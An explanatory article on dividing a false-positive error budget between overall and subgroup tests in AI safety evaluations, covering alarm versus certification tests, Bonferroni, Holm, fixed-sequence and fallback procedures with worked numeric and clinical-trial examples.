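# Dividing the False-Positive Budget Between Overall and Subgroup Safety Tests in AI Evaluations

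## What do an overall safety test and a subgroup test measure, and what is a false positive?

In the simplest safety evaluation of an AI model, an evaluator sends the model a set of prompts, a person or a second model scores each response as harmful or harmless, and the evaluator compares the share of harmful responses with a limit. The evaluator usually wants to know whether the model meets the limit both overall and in particular subgroups, such as prompts in one language or prompts that use one kind of attack. Each verdict is based on a finite number of prompts and can be wrong by chance, so reaching several verdicts from the same data raises the risk that at least one is wrong.

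Statisticians handle this with an error budget, written α, which is the largest probability of a false positive allowed across the whole evaluation, such as 5%. The overall test and all the subgroup tests have to share it. Medical researchers have long had to divide such a budget, because a clinical trial may test a drug in all its patients and again in one subgroup. Most of the theory comes from medicine.

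### What the two tests measure

A harmful-response rate depends on the evaluation as well as the model. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from a company lab, points out that the rate also depends on how the evaluator elicits responses, what the scoring rule counts as harm, which threats the evaluator has in mind and how the prompts were chosen. Scoring alone can change the rate substantially. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the rate reported by a judge model that makes mistakes. If a judge catches 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, the formula gives a reported rate of 13.5% for a model whose true rate is 10%.

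NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary from the US standards institute, distinguishes a model's performance on a benchmark's fixed set of questions from its performance across the wider population of similar questions. The two can differ even with perfect scoring, and the second is more uncertain because a different draw of questions would have given a different result. A safety limit only makes sense for the wider population, since a deployed model will face prompts that weren't in the test. An evaluation is therefore a sample of test cases, and its verdicts are only as good as the assumption that the prompts behave like a random draw.

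Take an evaluation of 2,000 prompts, 400 of them in one subgroup, say a single language. The subgroup share, r, is then 0.2. The limit is a harmful-response rate of 10%, overall and in the subgroup alike. The error budget is 5%, one-sided, meaning that each test looks for a departure from the limit in one direction only. Suppose that the model's true rate is 13% in the subgroup and 10.75% on the remaining prompts. The overall rate is the average of the two, weighted by size:

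0.2 × 13% + 0.8 × 10.75% = 2.6% + 8.6% = 11.2%

So the model exceeds the limit by 1.2 percentage points overall and by 3 points in the subgroup. The evaluator sees only the counts of harmful responses, not these true rates. The counts vary by chance, averaging 224 overall, including 52 in the subgroup.

An overall rate can hide a high subgroup rate because the subgroup has only a fifth of the weight. Each extra percentage point of harm in the subgroup therefore adds only 0.2 points to the overall rate. If the rate on the other 1,600 prompts were 9% instead of 10.75%, the overall rate would be 9.8%, which is inside the limit, even with the subgroup still at 13%. If the rate on the other prompts were 5%, the subgroup rate could rise to 30% before the overall rate reached the limit.

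Published figures have the same structure. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 gave harmless responses to 98.76% of requests that violate Anthropic's usage policy. That overall rate is the simple average of 98.45% with standard thinking and 99.06% with extended thinking. The corresponding harmful-response rates are 1.55% and 0.94%, a ratio of about 1.6. Readers can calculate this ratio because the card reports both modes, but they could not calculate it from the overall rate alone. The results can't be broken down by language because Anthropic ran these tests only in English.

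Farzaneh and Simeone (2026) likewise warn in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* that their bounds on average risk do not guarantee uniform performance across conditions. Conversely, a subgroup test uses only 400 of the 2,000 prompts, so a clean result is not evidence about the other 1,600.

### From a count to a verdict

In a hypothesis test, the evaluator starts by assuming a null hypothesis and rejects it only if the data would be surprising if it were true. For now, the null hypothesis is that the model meets the 10% limit. If the model's true rate of harmful responses is exactly 10%, 2,000 prompts will produce 200 harmful responses on average, and the measured rate will typically differ from 10% by about √(0.10 × 0.90 / 2,000), or 0.67 percentage points, which is called the standard error. For the subgroup's 400 prompts, the standard error is 1.5 points.

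Suppose the evaluator observes exactly the expected counts, 224 overall and 52 in the subgroup. The overall rate of 11.2% is 1.79 standard errors above the limit, and the subgroup rate of 13% is 2.00 above. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the null hypothesis is true (strictly, if the true rate is exactly at the limit, the least favourable case). The normal approximation gives a p-value of 0.037 for the overall test and 0.023 for the subgroup test. The evaluator rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value is no larger than the significance level, which must be set before the data come in. At a 5% level, the evaluator would reject the null hypothesis in each test taken on its own.

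Hemerik (2026), in the graduate-level introduction *Multiple Testing*, defines a p-value as valid if, when the null hypothesis is true, the probability of getting a p-value of c or less is at most c, for every c between 0 and 1. The significance level therefore caps the probability of a false positive, which is the rejection of a true null hypothesis. The p-value itself is not the probability that the model is safe.

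According to Hemerik, an evaluator who does not reject the null hypothesis makes no claim at all. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) likewise warns trial sponsors that a test may fail to reject the null hypothesis for many reasons other than the hypothesis being true, such as too small a sample.

A test's power is the probability that it rejects a false null hypothesis. At the 5% level, the overall test rejects if at least 223 of 2,000 responses are harmful, and the subgroup test rejects if at least 50 of 400 are. With true rates of 11.2% and 13%, this happens about 56% of the time for the overall test and 64% for the subgroup test. (These figures use the standard error at the limit; the slightly larger one at the true rates gives 55% and 62%.) The overall test therefore misses a real breach more than four times in ten. The subgroup test has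 more power with a fifth of the prompts because the subgroup's excess over the limit is 2.5 times as large as the overall excess, while its standard error is only √5, or about 2.24, times as large.

### Certification tests and alarm tests

The evaluator chooses whether to presume that the model meets the limit or breaches it. In an alarm test, the null hypothesis is that the model meets the limit. Rejecting that hypothesis raises an alarm, so a false positive is a false alarm. A certification test uses the opposite null hypothesis, that the model breaches the limit. Rejecting it certifies the model, so a false positive is a false assurance of safety.

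Feng and colleagues build a certification test: their null hypothesis is that the failure rate is at or above the limit, and the error they cap is certifying an unreliable model. (Their notation is a small trap. They write α for the limit on the failure rate, as Farzaneh and Simeone do, and use another letter for the error level.)

Here is how the same counts read in the two directions, with each test at the 5% level:

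| Reading of the count | Overall, 2,000 prompts | Subgroup, 400 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Certification test rejects: assurance of safety | 177 or fewer | 30 or fewer |
| Neither test rejects | 178 to 222 | 31 to 49 |
| Alarm test rejects: alarm | 223 or more | 50 or more |

With 224 harmful responses overall and 52 in the subgroup, the choice of direction hardly matters, because both alarms sound and neither result is close to earning a certificate. The choice matters in the middle row, where a result leads to neither an alarm nor a certificate. For example, an overall count of 190 is a rate of 9.5%, which is under the limit and raises no alarm. But a model exactly at the limit would produce 190 or fewer about 23% of the time, so there is no certificate either. A count of 215 is a rate of 10.75%, which is over the limit but still too low to raise an alarm. With either count, the model ships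 if the rule is to ship unless an alarm sounds, but not if the rule requires a certificate. This middle range runs from about 8.9% to 11.1% overall and from 7.5% to 12.5% in the subgroup, where it is wider because the sample is smaller.

Who is harmed by an error depends on the type of test. In a certification test, a false positive gives users and the public a model that is less safe than certified, while a false negative prevents the developer from releasing a safe model and users from using it. In an alarm test, a false positive burdens the developer with a needless investigation or delay, while a false negative lets a breach reach the public. A 5% cap on false positives therefore protects the public in a certification test and the developer in an alarm test. The other party is harmed by false negatives, so its protection has to come from the test's power.

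EPA's *MARSSIM Revision 2 Volume 2 Appendices* (2026), part of a manual on whether a site with residual radioactivity is clean enough to release, describes two choices of null hypothesis. In Scenario A the null hypothesis is that the site exceeds the release criteria, and in Scenario B that it meets them. The manual leans towards Scenario A, on the ground that wrongly holding back a clean site is better than wrongly releasing a contaminated one. According to the manual, a good survey benefits the site operator in Scenario A, because poor data can keep a clean site closed. In Scenario B it benefits the regulator, because poor data can let a contaminated site pass, so the manual requires a check of the survey's power afterwards.

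The same incentive exists in AI evaluations. If the example used 400 prompts instead of 2,000, with the overall rate still 11.2%, the power of the overall alarm test would drop from 56% to about 20%, and the test would miss the breach about four times in five. A developer that runs its own alarm tests therefore has no incentive to collect more data if it only wants to pass. By contrast, a model that needs a certificate and has a true rate of 8% would get one about nine times in ten with 2,000 prompts but fewer than four times in ten with 400, so its developer has a strong reason to pay for the larger sample.

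Certification is harder when the limit is very low. The EPA manual uses Scenario B when the criterion is "no added radioactivity", because no survey can show that a site is below zero. Limits just above zero are possible but require a large sample. Kaur considers an evaluator who certifies only after seeing no harmful output. If the true rate is 1%, the evaluator needs 299 prompts to keep the probability of false certification under 5%. The same calculation for a rate of 0.1% gives 2,995 prompts, which is more than the whole evaluation in the example.

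### Several tests, one budget

So far we have considered each test separately, at the full 5%. When several tests share one budget, the family-wise error rate is the probability that at least one of them gives a false positive. Without an adjustment for the number of tests, this rate grows quickly as tests are added.

Suppose an evaluator runs six alarm tests, on six languages with no prompts in common, each at the 5% level, and the model sits exactly at the limit in all six. Each test avoids a false alarm with probability 0.95. If the tests are independent, all six avoid one with probability 0.95^6, or 0.735, and the probability of at least one false alarm is

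1 − 0.95^6 ≈ 26%

The arithmetic is the same for certification tests, but the consequence is worse. If the model is slightly over the limit in every language, the evaluator has about a 26% chance of declaring it safe in at least one of them. That is the worst case for six independent tests of either kind. False alarms are much less likely when the model is well under the limit, as are false certificates when it is far over.

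A stricter level slows the growth in the chance of at least one false positive but doesn't stop it. At 2.5% per one-sided test, half the level in the example, the FDA calculates a chance of about 7% for three independent tests and 22% for ten. Farzaneh and Simeone calculate 39.5% for fifty tests at 1% each. An overall test and a subgroup test that share 400 prompts are not independent. Without independence, the chance for six tests at 5% each can be anywhere from 5% to 30%, according to *Multiple Testing, Multiple Comparisons* (2024), a page of online notes.

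Strong control means that the family-wise error rate stays within the budget whichever of the null hypotheses are true. This matters because the evaluator doesn't know the true rates. In the example both are above 10%, so every alarm about this model is correct and only a certification test could produce a false positive. But as far as the evaluator knows, the subgroup might breach the limit while the model as a whole does not, or the reverse. *Where Does the Union Bound Go?* (2026) states strong control as a bound on the probability of rejecting at least one true null hypothesis, for every possible state of the world. The FDA wants the same protection regardless of which and how many of a drug's supposed effects are absent.

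A rule can keep false alarms rare when the model meets the limit everywhere and still lack this property. For example, an evaluator might first run one combined test, at 5%, of whether the model meets the limit in all six languages, and test each language at 5% only if the combined test rejects. When the model meets the limit everywhere, a false alarm about any language requires the combined test to reject first, so the probability of at least one is no more than 5%. Statisticians call this weak control. But if the model fails badly in one language and sits at the limit in the other five, the combined test rejects almost every time. The evaluator then runs five unadjusted tests on languages with nothing wrong, and the probability of at least one false alarm is close to 1 − 0.95^5, about 23%. Evaluators who test subgroups presumably suspect that some are worse than others, and weak control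 doesn't limit false alarms in that case.

*Generalizations of the Familywise Error Rate* (Lehmann and Romano, 2005) proposes a looser standard for cases with so many tests that a few mistakes are tolerable. It caps the probability of k or more false rejections instead of the probability of even one. This may be reasonable for fifty alarm tests, since one false alarm leads to one investigation. It is harder to defend for certificates, because a single false one can expose everyone who uses the model in that language to harm.

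Strong control reduces power. In the example, two alarm tests at 5% each could together produce a false alarm up to 10% of the time. The simplest fix is to split a 5% budget equally, so that each test runs at 2.5%. Power then falls from 56% to 43% for the overall test and from 64% to 52% for the subgroup test. With the expected counts of 224 and 52, the subgroup test still raises an alarm because its p-value, 0.023, is below 0.025, but the overall test no longer does because its p-value is 0.037. If the evaluator had given 4% to the overall test and 1% to the subgroup test, the same counts would have set off only the overall alarm.

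## When must the error budget be divided at all?

Whether an evaluator has to divide the budget depends on how the test results determine the decision. If a single false positive can cause a wrong decision, every extra test raises the risk of a wrong decision, so the tests have to share the 5% budget. If the evaluator acts only when every test rejects its null hypothesis, each test can use the full 5%.

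### Certificates that require every test to pass

Suppose an evaluator certifies a model only if the overall test and every subgroup test pass, meaning that each one rejects the hypothesis of a breach. The error to guard against is certifying a model that breaches the limit somewhere. Take any group in which it does. Two steps show that the chance of this error is at most 5%:

1. The evaluator certifies the model only if every test passes, so the chance of a certificate is no larger than the chance that this group's test passes.
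2. This group's null hypothesis is true, so its test passes with probability at most 5%.

The proof works for any number of tests and doesn't assume they are independent, so it covers an overall test and a subgroup test that share 400 prompts. Statisticians call the procedure an intersection-union test. Its null hypothesis, a breach in at least one group, is the union of the separate null hypotheses. The evaluator rejects it only in the intersection of the separate rejection regions, where every separate null hypothesis is rejected.

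Berger (1980) worked this out for buyers of manufactured goods in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*. His example is upholstery fabric that must meet nine standards for strength, dimensional stability, colourfastness and flammability. He also showed that the buyer's risk reaches the full 5% when one property just fails its standard and all the others are very good. In the running example, this happens when the rate is exactly 10% in the subgroup and, say, 5% on the other prompts. The model then passes the overall test almost every time and wrongly passes the subgroup test about 5% of the time. If the rate were exactly 10% on all prompts, the model would be falsely certified only if both tests gave false positives, and the probability of that would be only about 1%.

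This protection makes a developer's safe model more likely to fail. If the model has a 90% chance of passing each of six independent tests, it passes all six 0.9^6, or 53%, of the time. If the tests aren't independent, the figure can be anywhere from 40% to 90%. To give the model a 90% chance of passing all six independent tests, each test needs about 98% power, which takes roughly 65% more prompts per test.

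Small subgroups limit how often a model can earn the joint certificate. A model with a true rate of 8% everywhere passes the 400-prompt subgroup test less than 40% of the time, so it can't earn the certificate more often than that. Needlessly running each test at 2.5% would lower this limit to about 25%. Berger points out that the undivided procedure is hard to improve on in one respect. Under stricter conditions, a 1952 theorem by Lehmann implies that no other rule gives an acceptable product a better chance of passing, among rules that have the same false-positive cap and never turn an acceptance into a rejection when measurements improve.

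Drug regulators accept the same logic. The FDA says no statistical adjustment is needed for "co-primary" endpoints, where a drug has to show a benefit on every one of several outcomes.

### Separate claims and single alarms

The proof fails if the evaluator certifies each language separately, because a false positive in one language then produces a false certificate whatever the other tests find. With six independent tests at 5% each, the risk of at least one false certificate is the 26% calculated earlier. Alarm tests have the same problem if any single alarm counts as a finding. The two-sided test is a familiar example. The lecture notes *Hypothesis Testing* build it from two one-sided tests, either of which can reject the null hypothesis, so a two-sided test at 5% normally gives each side 2.5%.

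| What the evaluator does | Error to cap | Level for each test |
|---|---|---|
| Certifies the model only if every test passes | Certifying a model that breaches the limit somewhere | The full 5% |
| Certifies each group that passes | At least one false certificate | A share of the 5% |
| Reports a breach after any alarm | At least one false alarm | A share of the 5% |
| Withdraws the model only if every alarm sounds | Withdrawing a model that meets the limit somewhere | The full 5% |

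An evaluator who plans an all-or-nothing certificate has to stick to it. If all six languages pass at 5% each, the evaluator may state all six claims. If five pass and one fails, the evaluator can't announce just the five, because that would move the evaluation from the first row of the table to the second, where testing each language at 5% is far too lenient.

Subgroup rates don't use up any of the error budget if a developer publishes them as a description and bases its decision on the overall test alone. The two rates for Claude Opus 4.1's thinking modes, for example, are estimates, and they don't need correcting for multiple tests unless someone uses them to decide a pass or a fail.

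It can still be unclear which tests belong together. Pawitan and Sjölander (2020), in *Dealing with multiple testing*, describe a cancer-drug study that compares ten patient characteristics. The smallest p-value is 0.007, for a measure of how well patients function. Splitting the 5% error budget equally over ten tests is equivalent to multiplying each p-value by ten. The smallest becomes 0.07, so nothing is significant. If the researchers had declared in advance that this measure was their main interest, the 0.007 would have needed no correction. A second team given only that variable could also claim significance from the same data. By the same logic, a developer could publish a separate report on each of six languages and correct none of the results.

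Deciding which tests should share an error budget is easier for a safety evaluation than for science in general, because an evaluation leads to a decision. Tests that could each cause the wrong decision share a budget, even if they appear in separate documents. Greenland and Hofman (2019), in *Multiple comparisons controversies are about context and costs, not frequentism versus Bayesianism*, likewise argue that the context and target of the inquiry determine which tests to adjust for, so the choice is not arbitrary.

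### Does correction make models less safe?

In alarm tests, dividing the error budget makes real harm easier to miss. Suppose an evaluator tests six languages with 400 separate prompts each, and one language has a true rate of 13%. If each test has a 5% false-positive rate, the alarm for that language sounds 64% of the time. If the evaluator splits the 5% equally, each test runs at 0.83% and the alarm sounds only about 35% of the time. Splitting also lowers the chance of at least one false alarm when all six languages are exactly at the limit, from 26% to 5%. But if a false alarm means a few days of investigation, that reduction doesn't justify missing real harm more often.

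Evidence for Action, a US programme that funds research on health equity, makes a similar argument about differences between social groups. It argues that when researchers have reason to expect an inequity, starting with a joint test only makes a real difference harder to detect, and they should often test for it directly without adjustment. An AI evaluator who already suspects that a model is weaker in certain languages is in much the same position.

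An evaluator might reply that this seems to abandon the error budget too quickly, and that a middle course is to allow a larger budget for false alarms.

A budget of 15% gives each of the six languages 2.5% and brings power back up to 52%. Running all six tests at 5% amounts to a budget of up to 30%. That may be reasonable for alarms, but the evaluator should state this budget in advance so readers know how many false alarms to expect.

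In certification tests, leaving out the correction endangers the public. For six separate certificates, splitting the error budget equally cuts the worst-case risk of at least one false certificate from 26% to about 5%. The split also makes safe models less likely to pass. A language with a true rate of 8% and 400 prompts earns its certificate only about 12% of the time, compared with almost 40% at the full level. The developer can make up for this by paying for more prompts, but users can do little about a false certificate.

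Greenland and Hofman consider the equal split, known as the Bonferroni correction, justified only if true positives are very unlikely to begin with and false positives do vastly more harm than false negatives. Both conditions must hold for everyone with a stake in the result, including the developer. A false assurance of safety may well do enough harm to users to meet the second condition. The first is more doubtful, because a well-trained model may really be within the limit in most languages. The case for applying the correction to safety certificates therefore depends mainly on the harm from false assurance, and it weakens as independent evidence of safety builds up.

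### The case against any adjustment

The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman argued against all such corrections in *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons* (1990). Adjustment reduces false positives where there is no real association, but it increases false negatives where there is one. According to Rothman, adjustment rests on a "universal null hypothesis" that chance is the first explanation for whatever researchers observe. He thought this undermined empirical research, which presumes that nature follows regular laws. He also thought scientists should be willing to explore leads that may turn out to be wrong.

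As Frane replies, Bonferroni adjustments limit the family-wise error rate even if only some of the null hypotheses are true. The point about the universal null hypothesis is therefore mistaken for any method with strong control. An evaluator who is sure that a model is unsafe in two of six languages can still want protection against false alarms in the other four.

Rothman's point about leads is stronger, but it assumes that someone will follow them up before anyone relies on them. Pawitan and Sjölander describe what happened in genetics when follow-up became a burden. From the 1980s to the early 2000s, researchers tested candidate genes for complex diseases, and few of their findings replicated. When whole-genome studies arrived, with around a million tests each, the field accepted a significance level of 0.00000005, even though so strict a level would miss many real signals. In a safety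 evaluation, an alarm is a lead in Rothman's sense, but a certificate isn't, because people rely on it straight away.

Greenland and Hofman accept informal judgement in place of correction when a study has one focused question and reports all its results with equal emphasis. They call informal judgement unwise when the hypotheses depend on one another, and likely to mislead in a broad search. *Analysis goals, error-cost sensitivity, and analysis hacking* (2021) similarly treats both condemning all adjustment and demanding it almost everywhere as unjustifiable extremes.

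Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, object to the whole framework. They rarely believe that an effect is exactly zero, so they worry less about rejecting a true null hypothesis than about getting the sign or size of an effect wrong. Instead of stricter tests, they propose a multilevel model, which treats the groups as draws from a common distribution and pulls each group's estimate towards the average. This pull, called partial pooling, is strongest for groups with little data and when the groups seem to differ little.

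Gelman and colleagues compared unadjusted tests with a multilevel model on 1,000 simulated datasets. They based the simulations on eight schools that coached pupils for a US college-admission test, and assumed that the true effects of coaching differed only slightly between schools. Each dataset allowed 28 comparisons between pairs of schools. Unadjusted tests found at least one significant difference in 47% of the datasets, and 63% of all the significant differences they found had the right sign. The multilevel model found at least one in 5% of the datasets, and 89% of its significant differences had the right sign.

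Gelman and colleagues' objection to null hypotheses of exactly zero has little force against a safety limit. The null hypothesis that the harmful-response rate is 10% or more covers a range of rates and can easily be true. A false certificate gets the sign of the difference between the true rate and the limit wrong, which is the kind of error they want to avoid.

Partial pooling itself is a serious alternative, but its protection depends on the model. Suppose that a language has a measured rate of 13% on 400 prompts, with a standard error of 1.5 points, and that the average across languages is 8%. The pooled estimate weights each figure by the inverse of its variance. If true rates vary between languages with a standard deviation of 1 point, the estimate is

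(13 / 1.5² + 8 / 1²) / (1 / 1.5² + 1 / 1²) ≈ 9.5%

This is under the limit, although the language's own data would have set off an alarm at 5%. If the standard deviation is 3 points, the pooled estimate is 12.0%, but six languages are too few to estimate that standard deviation more than roughly. Pooling is sensible if the language is typical of the group. If the model's safety training neglected it, the good results in other languages will hide a real breach. Gelman and colleagues acknowledge that their approach relies more heavily on the statistical model. Greenland and Hofman, who favour multilevel models, add that such models don't by themselves determine how serious each kind of error is.

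### Limiting the proportion of false findings

In 1995, Benjamini and Hochberg proposed limiting the false discovery rate, which is the expected proportion of false positives among all rejections (counted as zero if nothing is rejected). This is a looser aim than limiting the chance of even one false positive. Their procedure sorts the p-values of m tests from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is no more than k/m times the chosen rate, and rejects the k hypotheses with the smallest p-values. This keeps the false discovery rate at or below the chosen rate if the dependence among the tests meets certain conditions.

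The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure can have only modestly more power than the Bonferroni correction when there are few tests. Gelman and colleagues reanalysed a programme for premature and low-birth-weight babies at eight sites. They found an effect at seven sites without adjustment, six with Benjamini-Hochberg and five with Bonferroni.

For certificates, controlling only the false discovery rate can leave a high chance that at least one is false. Suppose a model is tested independently in fifty languages. It is so safe in forty that those tests always pass, and it is exactly at the safety limit in the other ten. With the false discovery rate controlled at 5%, the procedure tests those ten languages at a level of at least 41/50 × 5%, or 4.1%. The chance of at least one false certificate is about 34%, yet the false discovery rate is only 1% because it counts false certificates as a share of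 all those issued, including the forty correct ones. Those correct certificates don't protect someone who uses the model in a language with a false one. An equal split would hold the chance of any false certificate to about 1%.

The false discovery rate is a better fit for alarms. A team that screens fifty kinds of attack and investigates those its tests flag wants most of its investigations to find something, but can tolerate a few that don't. Xi, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Subgroup Identification and Individualized Treatment Policies*, make a similar distinction in medicine. They require strong control of the family-wise error rate for confirmatory claims about a subgroup, and often prefer the false discovery rate for exploring many candidates. In their workflow, an exploratory finding can't count as confirmatory evidence.

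An evaluator can also estimate how many findings are real without deciding which ones. In the cancer-drug study, Pawitan and Sjölander multiply the third-smallest p-value, 0.091, by the number of tests, ten, to estimate 0.91 false positives among the top three results, so about two of the three are likely to be real. That is a good enough reason to study the drug further, but not to approve it.

### What regulators and trial guidelines ask for

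Guidance on drug trials mostly concerns claims of benefit, which work like certification tests because a false positive puts an ineffective drug on the market. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs, an earlier draft of the FDA's guidance on multiple endpoints described a false conclusion that a drug is beneficial as the agency's primary concern, and gave 2.5% as the widely accepted cap on the chance of one. A separate FDA guideline, quoted by Pawitan and Sjölander, tells sponsors always to consider adjusting for multiple tests and to state in the analysis plan either the method or why none is needed. The FDA says in a summary of its guidance that exploratory endpoints need no adjustment because they generally don't support definitive conclusions. This guidance doesn't justify being equally strict with alarm tests, where a missed finding harms the public.

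The European Medicines Agency wrote its *Guideline on the investigation of subgroups in confirmatory clinical trials* (2019) mainly for the assessors who review trials. Its topics include heterogeneity and internal consistency, meaning whether an overall result also holds within the subgroups.

For AI, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers 33 guidelines for experiments that compare people given access to an AI system with people who have none. It recommends a significance level of 0.005 for new causal claims because false positives in a young field set bad precedents. It allows less stringent levels for direct replications and for very large pre-registered samples. Under the guidelines, researchers should specify subgroups in advance, keep confirmatory and exploratory analyses separate, and report when a subgroup analysis has too little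 power. The guidelines exclude benchmark evaluations, such as the harmful-response test in the running example, and nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research.

Running each test at a level of 0.005 partly substitutes for dividing the budget. Ten independent tests at that level have a combined false-positive risk of just under 5%, but fifty have a risk of 22%. In the running example, that level would also reduce the power of the overall alarm test from 56% to about 22%, and that of the subgroup test from 64% to about 28%.

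The same guidelines recommend interaction tests, which examine whether an effect differs between groups, instead of separate tests in each subgroup. They warn that an interaction test needs about four times the sample of a test for the main effect. An interaction test also compares the subgroup with the other prompts rather than with the safety limit. With the expected counts in the running example, the harmful-response rate is 13% in the subgroup and 10.75% on the other prompts. The difference of 2.25 points has a standard error of about 1.85 points and a one-sided p-value of 0.11, which is no clear evidence that the subgroup is worse. The subgroup's own test against the 10% limit, however, has a p-value of 0.023. If a model had a rate of 13% in every language, there would be no difference for an interaction test to detect, however large the sample.

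## By what rules can the budget be divided?

When several tests share an error budget, the evaluator needs a rule for setting each test's significance level. The simplest rules fix every level in advance. Under other rules, when a test rejects its null hypothesis, its share of the budget goes to the remaining tests. Those tests then run at higher significance levels, and the family-wise error rate still stays within the budget.

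To compare the rules, suppose an evaluator runs three alarm tests, one on all the prompts and one on the prompts in each of two languages, A and B. The budget is 5%. The p-values are 0.060 for the overall test, 0.011 for language A and 0.020 for language B.

### Fixed shares

The equal split, or Bonferroni correction, gives each test 0.05/3, or about 0.0167. The test for A raises an alarm because its p-value, 0.011, is below this level. The test for B does not, although it would have at 5%.

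The rule is valid because each test's chance of a false positive is at most its share of the budget, so the chance of at least one false positive is at most the sum of the shares, 5%. This holds whether or not the tests are independent, although the actual chance is lower than the sum when tests overlap.

The proof doesn't need equal shares either. In a weighted Bonferroni correction, the evaluator can choose any shares that add up to the budget. With 0.025 for the overall test and 0.0125 for each language, only the alarm for A sounds. With 0.01 for the overall test and 0.02 for each language, both language alarms sound. The evaluator has to choose the shares before seeing the p-values, since otherwise it could give the largest share to whichever test had the smallest p-value.

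### Holm's procedure

Holm's procedure, from 1979, starts with equal shares but reuses the share of every hypothesis it rejects. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and works through them:

1. The smallest, 0.011 for A, is below 0.05/3 = 0.0167, so the alarm for A sounds.
2. Two tests remain. The next p-value, 0.020 for B, is below 0.05/2 = 0.025, so the alarm for B sounds.
3. One test remains. The overall p-value, 0.060, is above 0.05, so the procedure stops.

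The risk of a false positive stays at or below 5% even though the levels rise as the procedure goes on. Suppose that two of the three null hypotheses are true. Before the procedure first rejects a true one, it can have rejected only the false one, so at that point at least two tests remain and the level is at most 0.025. Each of the two true hypotheses has at most a 2.5% chance of a p-value that low, so the total risk is at most 5%. The same argument works for any number of true hypotheses and any dependence between the tests.

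In the running example of 2,000 prompts, an equal split set off only the subgroup alarm. Holm's procedure first tests the subgroup at the same 2.5% level, but then compares the overall p-value of 0.037 with the full 5%, so both alarms sound. Holm's procedure can never reject fewer hypotheses than the equal split, because none of its levels is lower. The equal split has the practical advantage of converting directly into confidence bounds that hold for all groups at once, which is harder with Holm's procedure.

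In *StepCOPS*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) use Holm's procedure to choose among 24 configurations of a language model, which differ in features such as training, system prompt and text-generation settings. A jury of five judge models scores each response from 0 to 100. For each configuration, the researchers use 4,000 prompts to propose a floor, a score that fewer than 10% of responses should fall below. They then use 2,500 fresh prompts to test the null hypothesis that at least 10% of responses fall below the floor. Among the configurations that pass, they select the one with the highest floor. They can look at all the results before selecting because Holm's procedure limits the chance of wrongly certifying any of the floors.

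With 24 tests, the equal split uses a level of 0.0021 for every test, while Holm's level rises to 0.05/15, or 0.0033, by the tenth. In a worked example from Shihab and colleagues, Holm's procedure certified a tenth configuration that the equal split missed, which changed their selection. Over 500 trials, Holm's procedure raised the certified floor by 1.5 points over the equal split, and the selected configuration's floor held in 96.4% of trials, against a target of 95%. The guarantee covers only the jury's scores, so it is only as good a measure of safety as the jury is.

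### Fixed sequence

In a fixed sequence, the evaluator orders the tests beforehand and runs each at the full 5%, stopping at the first that fails to reject. If the overall test comes first, its p-value of 0.060 ends the procedure, and neither language alarm can sound. If the order is language A, language B, overall, both language alarms sound.

Each test can use the full 5% because the evaluator runs the tests in a fixed order and stops at the first one that doesn't reject its null hypothesis. The evaluator can't make a false positive without rejecting the first true null hypothesis in the order, and the chance of doing so is at most 5%. The drawback is that stopping leaves every later hypothesis untested. The FDA warns that important hypotheses low in a hierarchy might never get tested.

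This happened in the RADIANT trial. Kelly, Altorki and colleagues (2015), in *Adjuvant Erlotinib Versus Placebo in Patients With Stage IB-IIIA Non–Small-Cell Lung Cancer*, assigned 973 patients to erlotinib or a placebo for two years after lung-cancer surgery. Erlotinib blocks a protein called EGFR. The main outcome was disease-free survival, the time until the cancer returned or the patient died. The plan set out four tests in this order:

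1. Disease-free survival in all patients
2. Overall survival in all patients
3. Disease-free survival in patients whose tumours had activating EGFR mutations
4. Overall survival in the same subgroup

The first test failed, with a p-value of 0.324. In the 161 patients with the mutations, median disease-free survival was 46.4 months on erlotinib and 28.5 months on placebo, with a p-value of 0.039. Kelly and colleagues could not call this result statistically significant, because the plan didn't allow a subgroup test after the test in all patients failed. The second test, of overall survival in all patients, had a p-value of 0.335, so it would have prevented the subgroup test too.

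An equal split between the overall test and the subgroup test would not have supported the claim, because the subgroup's p-value of 0.039 is above 0.025. The subgroup test would have needed at least 78% of the budget. Testing the subgroup first would have succeeded. An interim analysis had used part of the budget, which lowered the threshold for the final analysis to 0.0445, but 0.039 is below that too.

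It isn't clear that the order blocked a true finding. The trial had not balanced its two arms by mutation status, and 30.5% of the subgroup's placebo patients had stage IIIA disease, compared with 17.6% of its erlotinib patients. The subgroup's placebo patients also did much worse than all placebo patients in the trial, whose median disease-free survival was 48.2 months. Kelly and colleagues concluded that the result was hard to interpret and deserved further study. A later review, *The emerging treatment landscape of targeted therapy in non-small-cell lung cancer*, mentions an analysis that found no disease-free survival benefit from erlotinib in patients with EGFR mutations.

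The order reflected what researchers knew when the trial began. They expected tumours with a lot of EGFR protein to respond, and strong evidence that mutations mattered arrived only after many patients had enrolled. In *Auto-adaptive Alpha Allocation*, Shentu, Chen and colleagues (2015) use RADIANT to show the risk of putting the overall population first. They point out that putting the subgroup first is also risky, because the trial may fail if the drug works no better in the subgroup or if the subgroup is smaller than expected.

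For AI evaluations, the sensible order depends on whether the tests are meant to raise an alarm or certify safety. In alarm tests, putting the overall test first is risky because a breach in one small language barely changes the overall rate. In certification tests, the overall test is often the most likely to pass because it uses the most prompts. If it passes, the subgroup test can run at the full 5%.

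### Fallback and graphical procedures

The fallback procedure also uses an order, but it reserves a share for each test so that one failure doesn't end everything. A test runs at its own share, plus the full level of the test just before it if that test rejected. With the order overall, A, B and shares of 0.025, 0.0125 and 0.0125, the procedure runs as follows:

1. The overall test fails at 0.025, because its p-value is 0.060. It passes nothing on.
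2. A runs at its own 0.0125. Its p-value of 0.011 is low enough, so the alarm sounds and A passes its 0.0125 to B.
3. B runs at 0.0125 + 0.0125 = 0.025. Its p-value of 0.020 is low enough, so this alarm sounds as well.

The order still matters. If B came before A, B would be tested at only 0.0125 and would not reach significance, so only A would trigger an alarm.

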